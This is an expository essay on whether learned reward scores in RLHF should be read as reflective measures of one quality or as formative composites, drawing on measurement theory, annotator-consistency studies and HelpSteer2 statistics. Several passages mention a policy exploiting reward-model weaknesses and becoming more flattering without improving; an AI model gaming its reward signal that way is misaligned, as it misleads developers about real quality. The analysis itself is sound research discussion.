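# Reflective and formative readings of learned reward scores

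## Reflective and formative measurement, and how a reward score is made

A reward model is an AI model that reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number, the reward score, which stands for how good people would judge the response to be. Developers use these scores to train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model being trained, called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits RLHF with the success of ChatGPT and now counts it as one part of post-training, alongside fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

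It is less obvious what a reward score represents. Measurement theory, which studies how scores relate to the properties they are supposed to capture, has two standard models. The score may estimate a single quality that causes people's judgments, or it may be an index that adds up separate attributes, such as correctness, helpfulness and harmlessness, with no further quality behind the sum. Which model holds affects what correlations to expect between attributes, whether their weights can be discovered or must be chosen, and what a policy achieves when training raises its score.

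### Thermometers and social standing

Suppose four thermometers hang in one room. Their readings differ a little, because each instrument has its own faults, but they rise and fall together, and they do so because the air warms and cools. In symbols:

y_i = λ_i η + ε_i

Here y_i is the reading of thermometer i, η (eta) is the temperature, and ε_i is the error specific to that thermometer. The loading λ_i is how strongly the reading responds to temperature. η is a latent variable because we can observe it only through instruments, and the readings are its indicators. The model is called reflective because the indicators reflect η. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) presents the same equation to machine-learning researchers, with an added constant for each indicator. This constant would cover a thermometer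 that always reads two degrees high.

The direction of causation is part of the model. Turning on the heating raises all four thermometer readings, but warming one bulb by hand raises only that reading and doesn't change the room's temperature. *Formative and Reflective Models* (Stenner, Burdick and Stone, 2008) also uses temperature as an example of a reflective construct, because manipulating the latent variable changes the indicators, while manipulating an indicator doesn't change the latent variable.

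Socioeconomic status, a person's standing in the social order, works the other way round. Sociologists usually compute it from income, education and occupation. Someone who finishes a degree gains status even if job and pay stay the same. Nobody gains status first and then finds that a degree has followed from it. So the construct moves to the left of the equation:

η = Σ γ_j a_j + ζ

The a_j are the components, each γ_j is the weight of a component, and ζ (zeta) is the part of status that the components leave out, perhaps inherited wealth. This is the formative model. If ζ is zero, status is an exact function of its components and is called a composite.

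In *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, Bollen and Bauldry (2011) treat the presence of ζ as an important distinction because it changes what the weights mean. When ζ is present, the components are causes of a latent variable that they do not fully determine. The weights then describe the components' effects on that variable, and they should come out the same, within sampling error, whichever later outcome a researcher uses to estimate them. In a composite, which has no ζ, the weights are a convention. A researcher can fix them in advance, for example by making them all equal, or fit them to predict some outcome, in which case a different outcome will give different weights. The components of a composite also need not belong to one concept. Bollen and Bauldry give the example of a composite that combines age, sex and race.

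The distinction goes back at least to the sociologist H. M. Blalock, who wrote of cause indicators and effect indicators in 1964. Bollen and Bauldry date the rapid spread of interest in it to a 1991 article by Bollen and Lennox, which contested the rule that good indicators must correlate with one another. Edwards and Bagozzi (2000), in *On the Nature and Direction of Relationships Between Constructs and Measures*, then asked how a researcher should decide, before looking at any data, the direction of causation between a construct and its measures. They apply the ordinary tests for causation to both directions: construct and measure must be distinct things and must vary together, the cause must come first, and rival explanations must be ruled out.

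One result is awkward for the textbook example. A survey answer about years of schooling is not schooling. It comes after the schooling and contains errors of memory and coding, so the answer is a reflective indicator of education, and it is the education that contributes to status. Ratings of a response's correctness have the same two-step structure. (Methodologists also dispute whether formative measurement deserves to count as measurement at all.)

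### What follows from each model

Put two reflective indicators on a standard scale, with variance 1, and give η variance 1 as well. The errors are independent of η and of each other, so η is all that the two indicators share, and their correlation is the product of their loadings:

corr(y_1, y_2) = λ_1 λ_2

Two indicators with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 must have a correlation of 0.56. A third indicator with a loading of 0.6 must correlate 0.48 with the first and 0.42 with the second. The loadings can also be calculated from the correlations: 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 is 0.64, the square of the first loading. Factor analysis recovers loadings this way, without anyone observing η. With a fourth indicator, there are more correlations than loadings, and the model becomes testable. If the fourth loading is 0.5, the correlation of indicators 1 and 2 times that of 3 and 4 is 0.168, and the other two ways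 of pairing the indicators give the same product. The differences between these products are called tetrads, and statisticians test whether they are zero in real data.

The formative equation has no comparable implication, because it does not explain why its components vary together. Income and education, for example, correlate for reasons outside the equation. Two components could both have positive weights in the construct even if they correlated at −0.4.

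Both patterns appear in a dataset that Bollen and Bauldry use, which contains 483 Americans' answers to health questions in the 1991 General Social Survey. Self-rated health and satisfaction with one's health are plausibly effects of how healthy a person feels, and they correlate at 0.56. Being hospitalised or disabled in the last year and being hospitalised or disabled in the four years before that are plausibly causes of how healthy a person feels, and they correlate at −0.23.

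Most reliability statistics for questionnaires assume that measurement is reflective. The most common, Cronbach's alpha, equals k r / (1 + (k − 1) r) for k standardised items with an average correlation of r, so it rises with the correlation between items. Two thermometers that correlate at 0.56 have an alpha of 0.72. Three uncorrelated components of a status index have an alpha of zero, though the index may be sound. Jarvis, in *Confusing Reflective & Formative Scales*, describes how researchers who treat a formative scale as reflective delete the items that correlate poorly with the rest, and so lose content that no other item covers. In simulations by Jarvis and colleagues, treating a formative construct as reflective inside a larger statistical model biased the regression estimates by as much as 555 percent. Muñoz (2025), in *A formative measurement validation methodology for survey questionnaires*,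 points out that high agreement between formative items makes them redundant and their weights unstable.

Deleting an item from a reflective measure does much less harm than deleting one from a formative measure. If four thermometers have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of half a degree, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 0.25 degrees. With three thermometers, it rises to about 0.29, so the average is a slightly worse estimate of the same temperature. Franke, Preacher and Rigdon (2008) give the general rule that removing a reflective indicator may affect reliability but doesn't change the nature of the construct. Removing income from an index of socioeconomic status, however, changes what the index measures. A parish priest and a surgeon would then have about the same score if their schooling and occupational prestige were about equal.

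Correlations can only partly settle which model is right. If indicators that should all rise with η turn out to be unrelated or negatively related, that is evidence against the reflective model. High correlations are much weaker evidence for it, since the components of a composite can also correlate strongly. *Three representations of the Ising model* (Kruis and Maris, 2016) gives a stronger result for yes-or-no variables. In one of its models, a latent variable causes all the observed variables. In another, the observed variables are independent causes of a common effect, and the researcher sees only the cases in which the effect occurred. The two models give exactly the same distribution of data, so no amount of such data can distinguish them.

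Stenner and colleagues show why this matters with an older analysis that treated nine facts about 490 parolees, such as holding a high school diploma or planning to live with a spouse or children, as indicators of a latent ability to complete parole. The model fitted fairly well overall, though individual items were unstable. But a diploma surely helps a parolee succeed and is hardly a symptom of success. Researchers can settle such questions by changing one variable and seeing whether the other changes. When they can't intervene, Bollen and Bauldry suggest a thought experiment in which researchers imagine the latent variable changing and ask whether every indicator would change, then imagine one indicator changing and ask whether the latent variable would.

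### How developers make and use a reward score

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain the usual pipeline with an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another answers that as of its last update it is Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions change, and suggests checking a recent source. The preferred answer is the one that names Ramaphosa. It is also longer and more cautious, so the choice alone leaves open which of these properties earned the preference. A reward model learns from many thousands of choices like this one, in roughly these steps:

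1. Developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on good answers that people have written. This gives them a starting policy.
2. They collect comparisons. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, which is much easier than writing an ideal answer.
3. They build the reward model from a pretrained language model. They remove the final layer, which predicts the next word, and attach a "head" that turns the model's internal representation of the prompt and response into a single number. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, an openly available model, that representation is a list of 4,096 numbers.
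4. They adjust the reward model's parameters until the responses that annotators preferred tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. The usual formula for this comes from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their scores.
5. They train the policy. It writes responses to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of the kinds of response that score well. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the best-known algorithm; *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) lists several others, including RLOO and GRPO.

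The goal in the last step is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r(x, y) is the reward score of response y to prompt x, E stands for the average over prompts and responses, π is the policy and π_ref is the starting policy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as the two policies come to assign different probabilities to responses, and τ sets the price of that drift. Liu and colleagues give the reason for the penalty: without it, the policy may exploit weaknesses of the reward model when it should be getting better.

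On the reflective reading, such exploitation is like warming a thermometer with your hand, because it raises the score without improving the quality the score is meant to measure. On the composite reading, there is no separate quality behind the score, so a policy that raises whichever component is easiest to raise has, by definition, achieved a real increase. Anyone who dislikes the result has to object to the weights or to what the composite leaves out.

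The way a reward score is made is compatible with both readings. Liu and colleagues use reflective language when they describe the reward as an unobserved "latent utility" that researchers infer from annotators' choices. But in the simple form they write down, the head computes the score as a weighted sum of the internal features, with no ζ, so in form the score is a composite of thousands of unnamed components. Nobody chose the weights, which training fitted to predict the annotators' choices. Edwards and Bagozzi quote the sociologist David Heise, whose 1972 description of a formative construct as "the composite that best predicts the dependent variable" fits the reward score surprisingly well.

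### Attributes in, judgments out

Two kinds of data could serve as indicators of response quality. Annotators make overall judgments by choosing between two responses or giving one response a general rating. They may also rate attributes such as correctness and verbosity separately. A response's quality precedes the overall judgment and plausibly causes it. Attributes look more like components of quality, as income and education are components of socioeconomic status.

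Treating judgments as reflective indicators assumes that annotators all respond to the same underlying quality, as thermometers in one room respond to the same temperature. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that RLHF practice takes this for granted by assuming that each person has a preference about a response, that the annotation task captures it, and that pooling annotators who disagree recovers the true signal. They are mostly concerned with the first two assumptions. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Each may be consistent, so repeating the question would not expose the problem. Their ratings lack measurement invariance, which Sühr and colleagues define formally. For annotators, it requires that responses with the same η receive the same distribution of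 ratings whichever group rates them.

When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out highly inconsistent annotators in a study that drew on two feedback datasets, majority verdicts on harm flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If the annotators had been interchangeable measures of η, removing a few would have reduced precision somewhat but left the average roughly unchanged. The excluded annotators were noisy, but they also leaned in one direction, either because they had a constant bias or because they were responding to something other than η.

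Attribute ratings are hard to classify as reflective or formative. Edwards and Bagozzi discuss a close parallel in job satisfaction, which researchers often measure with questions about particular facets of a job. The researchers then compute reliability statistics as if overall satisfaction had caused the answers. More plausibly, each answer reflects satisfaction with one facet, and satisfaction with the facets together produces the overall attitude. Similarly, a correctness rating reflects the response's correctness, with some error, and correctness contributes to quality. But an overall impression can also influence the attribute ratings. An annotator who likes a response may rate it higher on every attribute, which psychologists call a halo effect. The ratings then behave partly like reflective indicators of that impression, whatever the developer intended them to be.

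Since judgments and attributes are different variables, one model can have both. The model with multiple indicators and multiple causes (MIMIC), which Bollen and Bauldry trace to work by Jöreskog and Goldberger in 1975, simply joins the two equations:

η = Σ γ_j a_j + ζ

y_i = λ_i η + ε_i

Attributes feed into η and judgments flow out of it. Suppose that correctness and harmlessness are uncorrelated across responses and enter η with weights of 0.6 and 0.5, and that two annotators' overall ratings have loadings of 0.8 and 0.7. With everything standardised, ζ has a variance of 0.39, and the correlations have to be these:

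| | Harmlessness | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Harmlessness | | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Annotator 1 | | | 0.56 |

The two annotators' judgments correlate at 0.56 although the attributes they respond to are uncorrelated. The ratio of 0.48 to 0.42 also equals the ratio of 0.40 to 0.35, because the attributes affect both annotators' judgments only through η. Data could violate this constraint. If one annotator cared mainly about correctness and the other mainly about harmlessness, the ratios would differ, and a single η could not account for the attributes' effects on both sets of judgments.

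By Bollen and Bauldry's account of when such a model can be estimated, attribute ratings alone are not enough to estimate the weights, so somebody has to set them. With one judgment per response, regressing the judgment on the attributes gives the weights, but the unexplained remainder mixes ε with ζ, so it may be annotator error or an attribute that nobody listed. A second judgment with independent errors lets us estimate the two separately. In the example, 0.34 of the 0.56 comes from correctness and harmlessness, and the other 0.22 is quality that both annotators noticed and neither attribute covers.

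On the health survey, a MIMIC model with doctor's visits and periods of hospitalisation or disability as causes and the two self-assessments as effects fits well (a chi-square of 1.66 on 2 degrees of freedom, where small values mean good fit). A model that treats all five variables as reflective fits badly (a chi-square of 61.39 on 5 degrees of freedom). Bollen and Bauldry caution that other models might fit just as well. *Constructed measures and causal inference* gives more reason to doubt that a single η can be found. It argues that whatever is causally active behind a construct usually has several dimensions, so real data will often violate both reflective and formative models. In reward data, one sign of this would be annotators whose ratios do not match.

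## One score learned from pairwise choices

Annotators who supply the data for a standard reward model repeatedly choose the better of two responses, without giving numbers or rating individual attributes. If any reward score should be read as reflective, this one should, because the data consist entirely of overall judgments.

### From choices to a score

The Bradley–Terry model turns scores into chances. Let r_w be the score of the response the annotator chose and r_l the score of the one the annotator rejected. Liu and colleagues write the chance of that choice as

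P(w beats l) = σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being chosen. The higher-scoring option has a 73 percent chance when the gap is 1 point, 88 percent when it is 2 and 95 percent when it is 3. Each extra point multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7.

The loss for one comparison is −log σ(r_w − r_l). If the chosen response scores 1 higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it scores 1 lower, the loss is 1.31. Training raises the chosen response's score relative to the other's, and the size of this push equals the probability that the model gave to the opposite choice, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. So if 73 of 100 annotators choose the same response, the pushes in the two directions cancel when that response scores 1 higher (73 × 0.27 = 27 × 0.73).

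Only the gap enters these formulas, and both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. A developer could therefore add any function of the prompt, c(x), to every score:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

The c(x) cancels in every comparison, so the probabilities and the loss stay the same. Suppose two answers about the South African president score 2.0 and 0.5, and two poems about autumn score 0.3 and −1.2. Adding 10 to both poems' scores would fit the annotators' choices equally well. We can tell from the choices which poem is better, but not whether the better poem has less quality than the better answer about the president, or far more.

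A trained network outputs a definite number for every response, but the choices don't determine the overall level of the scores for a prompt. That level depends on the network's starting point and on how it generalises. Liu and colleagues advise developers either to impose a normalisation or to read the scores only as comparisons and rankings. The undetermined level doesn't affect policy training in principle, because c(x) adds the same amount to the objective whatever the policy writes.

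The gap between two scores measures how reliably people choose one response over the other. It measures an amount of quality only if annotators' errors have the same spread for every pair. If annotators perceive quality with errors of spread s, the learned gap is the difference in quality divided by s, so halving the errors doubles the gap without any change in the responses. A response that loses 95 percent of its comparisons because of a misspelt word scores 2.9 points lower. If many annotators miss a dangerous factual error, so that the accurate response wins only 60 percent of the time, the response with the error scores only 0.4 points lower.

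### One quality behind all the choices

On the reflective reading, each response y to a prompt has a quality q(y). Annotator i perceives that quality plus a personal error, and picks the response that seems better:

u_i(y) = q(y) + ε_i(y)

If the errors ε are independent and have a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. All disagreement between annotators comes from these errors.

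This has consequences that data could contradict. With a gap of 1, two annotators should agree 61 percent of the time (0.73² + 0.27²), and once we know the gap, knowing one annotator's choice should not help us predict the other's. Psychometricians call this local independence. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) traces it to Charles Spearman's 1904 work on intelligence. Gaps must also add together. If A beats B 73 percent of the time and B beats C equally often, A must beat C 88 percent of the time. This constraint serves the same purpose as tetrads do for four correlated indicators.

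The 73 percent is ambiguous. It could mean that every annotator has a 73 percent chance of choosing A, or that 73 percent of annotators would always choose A and the others never would. Borsboom and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in test theory, where "a 70 percent chance of a correct answer" may describe one test-taker, John, or the share of people at his level who always get the item right. They point out that nothing in the standard model connects the two readings, and that results from a test taken once can't distinguish them. Most preference data can't either, because annotators seldom judge the same pair twice. But under the second reading, annotators differ from one another in a lasting way, which is hard to describe as error.

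### Does the quality have to exist?

Borsboom and colleagues compare three views of what a latent variable is. A realist holds that it exists whether or not anyone measures it. A constructivist regards it as a fiction, though perhaps a useful one. An operationalist equates it with the calculation that produces the score. They argue that only realism is consistent with how researchers use reflective models.

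They object to operationalism because it gives every test its own latent variable. A test made of items a and b would measure one thing, a test made of b and c would measure another, and nobody could ask whether all three items measure the same thing. By the same reasoning, two reward models with different training data would measure different qualities by definition, so neither would be mistaken when they disagreed about a response.

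They also argue from the possibility of error. If John scores higher than Jane on an intelligence test, Jane may still be more intelligent under the theory, and we can even calculate the probability of such a mistake. For a mistake to be possible, they write, "there must be something to be wrong about". Developers talk as if the same were true of reward scores when they complain that a policy has exploited its reward model without getting any better.

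A good fit does not prove that the latent variable exists. Borsboom and colleagues give a counterexample from a 1978 paper by Wood. If people toss coins and a researcher records the tosses as answers to test items, the data perfectly fit the Rasch model, in which the chance of a correct answer is σ(ability − difficulty). The Bradley–Terry formula has the same shape, and choices made by annotators who tossed a coin for every pair would also fit it perfectly, with equal scores for all responses.

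Hood (2013), in *Psychological Measurement and Methodological Realism*, defends a weaker requirement. A reflective model is a hypothesis, and a researcher can test it while staying agnostic about the entities in it. The researcher only has to think that evidence could, in principle, justify belief in something unobservable. But Hood grants that anyone who estimates a person's ability is committed to the view that the ability exists, which is a large concession if reward scores are supposed to be estimates.

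Peterson, in *Methodological empiricism and the choice of measurement models in social sciences*, thinks even Hood asks too much. Peterson argues that researchers need only believe that the model is empirically adequate, meaning consistent with what they observe. The argument rests on a questionnaire about psychological needs at work, with a sample of 1,200. A model that uses all twelve questions and a model that uses only six both pass the usual tests of fit. The two are incompatible, so if passing the tests justified believing a model true, researchers would be justified in believing a contradiction. A realist might object that the six-question model fits better on all four measures, and that an acceptable fit doesn't require anyone to believe either model.

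Peterson's position would still suit many developers. They can call a reward model adequate if it predicts annotators' choices on new pairs, and they can check that without believing in q. The difficulty comes when a policy's responses score highly and annotators choose them, but somebody objects that the responses have merely become more flattering. On the empiricist view, the reward model has made no error, because it predicted the choices correctly. The objector must have in mind a quality that annotators can misjudge when they choose.

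Researchers also disagree about what a latent variable causes. Borsboom and colleagues hold that differences in a trait between people can cause differences in test scores even if the trait has no causal effect within any one person. Weinberger objected that a cause must also operate within the individual. In *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom (2015) credits this objection with spelling out the strong assumptions behind such models. Reward models raise a similar problem because they learn from differences between existing responses, whereas policy training depends on what happens when a response's features change.

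### A score computed from features

Liu and colleagues note that fitting a reward model with a linear head amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between two responses' features. Such a model's score is a weighted sum of features, which raises the question of whether the score is formative.

A composite can serve as an estimate of something else, so the way a score is calculated doesn't settle whether it is reflective or formative. Borsboom and colleagues distinguish the latent variable in a theory from the "operational" one that researchers calculate, which is always a function of observations and usually a weighted sum. An extraversion score, for example, adds up a person's answers, yet the theory behind it is reflective. In a rejoinder to critics of the sum score, Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom argue that when a suitable latent-variable model fits the data, it justifies using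 the plain total of the item scores as well as the estimated latent score.

Reward models differ from questionnaires, though, because the features of a response help make it good or bad, whereas answers on an extraversion questionnaire are effects of extraversion. A reward model is more like a weather forecast that predicts thermometer readings from cloud, wind and season. Those conditions affect the temperature, which is a real quantity and in turn affects the readings. This is the MIMIC arrangement, with text features as the causes and annotators' choices as the indicators.

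A reward score can therefore be both a composite of features and an estimate of q, provided that the features affect everyone's choices only through the same q. Under that condition, some annotators may choose more noisily than others, but they can't differ over whether accuracy matters more than warmth.

### Annotators who contradict themselves

A more basic requirement is that annotators have stable judgments. Ghafouri and colleagues examined this in PRISM, where people score chatbots' responses, and in PluriHarms, where 100 annotators rate how harmful prompts are. Both datasets use 100-point scales instead of pairwise choices, so they are indirect evidence about Bradley–Terry models, but the scales can measure how much a judgment changes.

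Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for annotators who had scored the same answer from the same model to the same prompt more than once. They found 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points, and the average difference was 35. One annotator saw a chatbot reply to "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, in which the annotator has no preference and supplies a number because the task requires one. They classed another 14 as preferences the annotator had constructed on the spot. A noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and then 54, perhaps because it looked balanced the first time and evasive the second.

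All 44 cases were inconsistent, so those shares describe only the kinds of inconsistency. It is unclear how common inconsistency is. In the main count for PRISM, the rate was 20 percent of closely similar pairs, but in a robustness check on a far larger set of pairs it was 55 percent.

In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues compared prompts that make the same request in different words. For three such pairs of prompts, 71 percent of annotators' paired ratings differed by at most 15 points, and 17 percent differed by more than 30. Two versions of a request for ways to defeat a nuclear reactor's safety systems received average ratings of 80 and 65.

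A reflective model can account for much of this. Random errors lower the loadings, and a larger panel averages them out. The reactor prompts are harder to handle because their wording shifted the average, so a larger panel would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong value.

The 13.2-point shift and the 18.6 percent of flipped verdicts also come from PluriHarms and concern a bias of this kind. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm. For each annotator, they divided the variance of ratings within a theme by the variance expected if the same annotator's ratings were grouped at random. Annotators with ratios below the median, whom they regard as consistent, rated prompts an average of 13.2 points more harmful than the others did. The 18.6 percent comes from simulated panels of five, which decided by majority vote with a cut-off of 50 points.

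Removing one half of the annotator pool would shift the pool's average by only about half of the 13.2 points. With panels of five, almost any change of membership can flip prompts near the cut-off. The ratio doesn't directly measure self-contradiction, because an annotator who finds some privacy prompts harmless and others appalling will have a high variance within the theme, perhaps for good reason. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. Still, independent errors wouldn't explain why one half of the pool finds the prompts more harmful than the other.

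Pairwise choices would remove some of the difference between annotators' ratings. An annotator who rates everything 13 points higher than a colleague may still make the same choice in every pair. Disagreement about the order of the responses is a more serious problem for a pairwise reward model.

### When "helpful" has several meanings

That can happen when annotators interpret "helpful" differently. Suppose a user says they just lost their job. Response A explains the rules on unemployment benefit, and response B offers comfort. Annotators who want information will tend to choose A, and those who want emotional support will tend to choose B.

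Such choices violate measurement invariance, which for pairwise data requires

P(choice | q, group) = P(choice | q)

where q stands for the qualities of both responses. Say A leads by 2 points for the first group and trails by 1 for the second, so that the groups choose A 88 percent and 27 percent of the time. If the groups are equally large, A wins 57 percent of all comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry model fits a gap of 0.3. Neither group has a gap of 0.3, and it isn't the average of their gaps either, which is 0.5.

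Since repeating the question wouldn't expose the problem, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend other methods: comparing how groups respond to the same item, running a factor analysis for each group, and interviewing annotators about what they took the question to mean. The diagnosis affects the remedy. If people understand "helpful" alike but want different things, a developer might personalise the model. If they understand the word differently, the developer should rewrite the question. (Replacing the annotators with an AI judge would leave the word just as ambiguous.)

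### What a pooled score adds up

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when annotators' choices depend on hidden context, the fitted Bradley–Terry scores rank responses by Borda count, which is a response's average probability of beating the others. Hidden context is anything that affects the choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is or which criterion they applied.

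The proof uses the fact that training settles when the scores predict, for every response, the same number of wins as it has in the data. Predicted wins rise with a response's score, so the response with more wins must end up with the higher score, whatever caused the wins.

Take three responses and two groups of annotators. Sixty percent rank them A, B, C and forty percent rank them B, C, A. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, this is the result:

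| | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.24 |
| B | 0.40 | – | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.55 |
| C | 0.40 | 0 | – | 0.20 | 0 |

B gets the highest score although most people prefer A to B. A beats each of the others head to head, so voting theorists would call it a Condorcet winner. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the possibility of passing over such a winner among the known failures that RLHF inherits from the Borda rule. The fitted scores also predict that A will beat B only 42 percent of the time, when the true figure is 60 percent. Someone with many judgments of each pair could see that the model fits badly, but with only one judgment per pair, the misfit would look like ordinary disagreement.

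Without C, A would win. Nobody's favourite is C, and yet its presence in the comparisons reverses the order of the other two. That is very odd behaviour for a measurement of quality, since measuring a third room can't change which of two rooms is warmer. It makes sense for a composite. Give each group's first choice 1 point, its second 0.5 and its last 0, and the average win rates are

- A: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60
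- B: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.70
- C: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20

This is the formative equation with no ζ. The components are the two groups' rankings, and the weights are the groups' shares of the annotator pool. If the first group made up more than two-thirds of the pool, A would rank first. Whoever recruits the annotators sets these weights, probably without thinking of it that way.

The composite also leaves out how strongly people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users come from richer families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. For the poorer minority, the information is very valuable. If 80 percent of users lose 1 unit of benefit from seeing it and 20 percent gain 10, the average effect is a gain of 1.2 units, but the answer that omits the grants is preferred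 in 80 percent of comparisons and gets the higher score. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring intensity has advantages, because catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

The reflective reading holds under some conditions. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the score ranks responses by average utility if the deviations from that average are independent and identically distributed across responses, with a mild condition on their shape. Those are roughly the errors that the reflective model assumes. They also show that outside such cases, no deterministic method can always recover this ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, so a bigger reward model wouldn't help.

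Unlike a measuring instrument, annotators can have a stake in the result, so they can also manipulate the score by misreporting their preferences. If the 60 percent who prefer A falsely rank B last, B's average win rate drops from 0.70 to 0.40 and A wins.

The Borda theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a score that can vary freely from one response to the next. In practice, none of these conditions holds exactly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* adds, citing Dai and Fleisig, that elections have a fixed list of candidates, while a language model's possible outputs form a vast structured space and the model changes as developers collect data. In a simulation, however, Siththaranjan and colleagues found that learned scores followed the Borda count closely. Their alternatives were numbers between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, each alternative's utility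 equalled its value. From 0.8 upwards, its utility was either twice its value or zero, with equal probability, depending on a hidden variable. Average utility keeps rising past 0.8, but the average win rate falls from about 0.9 to 0.5, and the learned score fell with it.

To detect hidden context in real data, they trained reward models that output a distribution of scores for each response, and used these distributions to calculate r², the share of the variation in utility that the response accounts for. In their dataset, which came from Anthropic, annotators made some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. In one version of the method, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness comparisons and 0.77 for the harmlessness comparisons, but only 0.53 when they trained on both together without labeling which was which. The dataset's designers knew the hidden context in this case. If annotators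 rate such attributes separately, developers can see what goes into the score, though they then have to decide how to weight each attribute.

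## HelpSteer2: rated attributes and a hand-weighted sum

In June 2024, researchers at NVIDIA released HelpSteer2, a dataset of 21,362 rated responses, two to each prompt (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). A reward model they trained on the ratings reached 92.0 percent accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs of better and worse responses. This was the highest score at the time, although rival datasets were more than ten times larger. HelpSteer2 suits a comparison of the two readings because annotators rated both the overall helpfulness of each response and several of its attributes, and because the researchers published the weights they used to add up the ratings.

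### Ratings of the parts and of the whole

At least three annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 on five attributes. Correctness covers both accuracy and completeness. Coherence means clarity and self-consistency. Complexity ranges from language a child could follow to expert language, and verbosity ranges from terse to long-winded. The guidelines describe the fifth attribute, helpfulness, as an "overall quality rating".

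When annotators' helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points, two more people rated the response. Wang and colleagues kept the three sets of ratings that agreed best, averaged them, and dropped responses on which the annotators still disagreed widely. This process removed about half of all annotations. They measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements most, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

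| Attribute | Mean | Standard deviation | Correlation with helpfulness | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.87 | 1.27 | 1 | 0.791 |
| Correctness | 2.96 | 1.27 | 0.943 | 0.793 |
| Coherence | 3.64 | 0.65 | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Complexity | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.181 | 0.427 |
| Verbosity | 2.00 | 0.76 | 0.060 | 0.548 |

The researchers themselves use formative language. In *HelpSteer*, their paper on the dataset's predecessor, which had one annotator per response, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) refer to "the various aspects that make responses helpful". On this view, making a response more correct makes it more helpful. But annotators also rated helpfulness directly, so the data have the MIMIC layout, with attributes as inputs and an overall judgment as the output.

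### Reading the correlations both ways

Suppose one quality causes all five ratings, and the helpfulness rating measures it without error. Then each correlation with helpfulness in the table is a loading, and correctness and coherence must correlate at 0.943 × 0.498, or about 0.47. Complexity and verbosity should be almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01.

Wang and colleagues published each attribute's correlation with helpfulness but not the correlations among the other attributes. Given the two known correlations, the missing one could be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.76. The dataset is public, so anyone can check the prediction of 0.47.

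The first HelpSteer dataset allows a closer estimate of the correlation between correctness and coherence. Wang and colleagues found that correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity together explained 73.0 percent of the variance in helpfulness. Correctness correlated with helpfulness at 0.8525, so it explained 72.7 percent on its own. Coherence correlated with helpfulness at 0.635, so it must overlap heavily with correctness to add so little. If both figures come from the same responses, the correlation between correctness and coherence must have been between 0.69 and 0.79. Using helpfulness as a stand-in for the common factor would give a predicted correlation of 0.54.

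So the helpfulness rating was not the common factor in that dataset. A single factor could still underlie all three ratings if the helpfulness rating contains error, but correctness would then need a loading of at least 0.96, which would make the factor almost identical to the correctness rating.

These figures also fit the formative reading poorly. If four aspects make a response helpful, it is odd that three of them add only 0.3 percentage points to what correctness explains. Each contribution was statistically significant, but with 37,120 responses even a tiny effect would be. Perhaps helpfulness in these tasks is mostly correctness. The definitions also overlap, and an annotator might well see them as the same question. In the HelpSteer2 guidelines, a response earns full marks for correctness only if it completes the whole task, and full marks for helpfulness if it is fully aligned with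 what the prompt was asking for.

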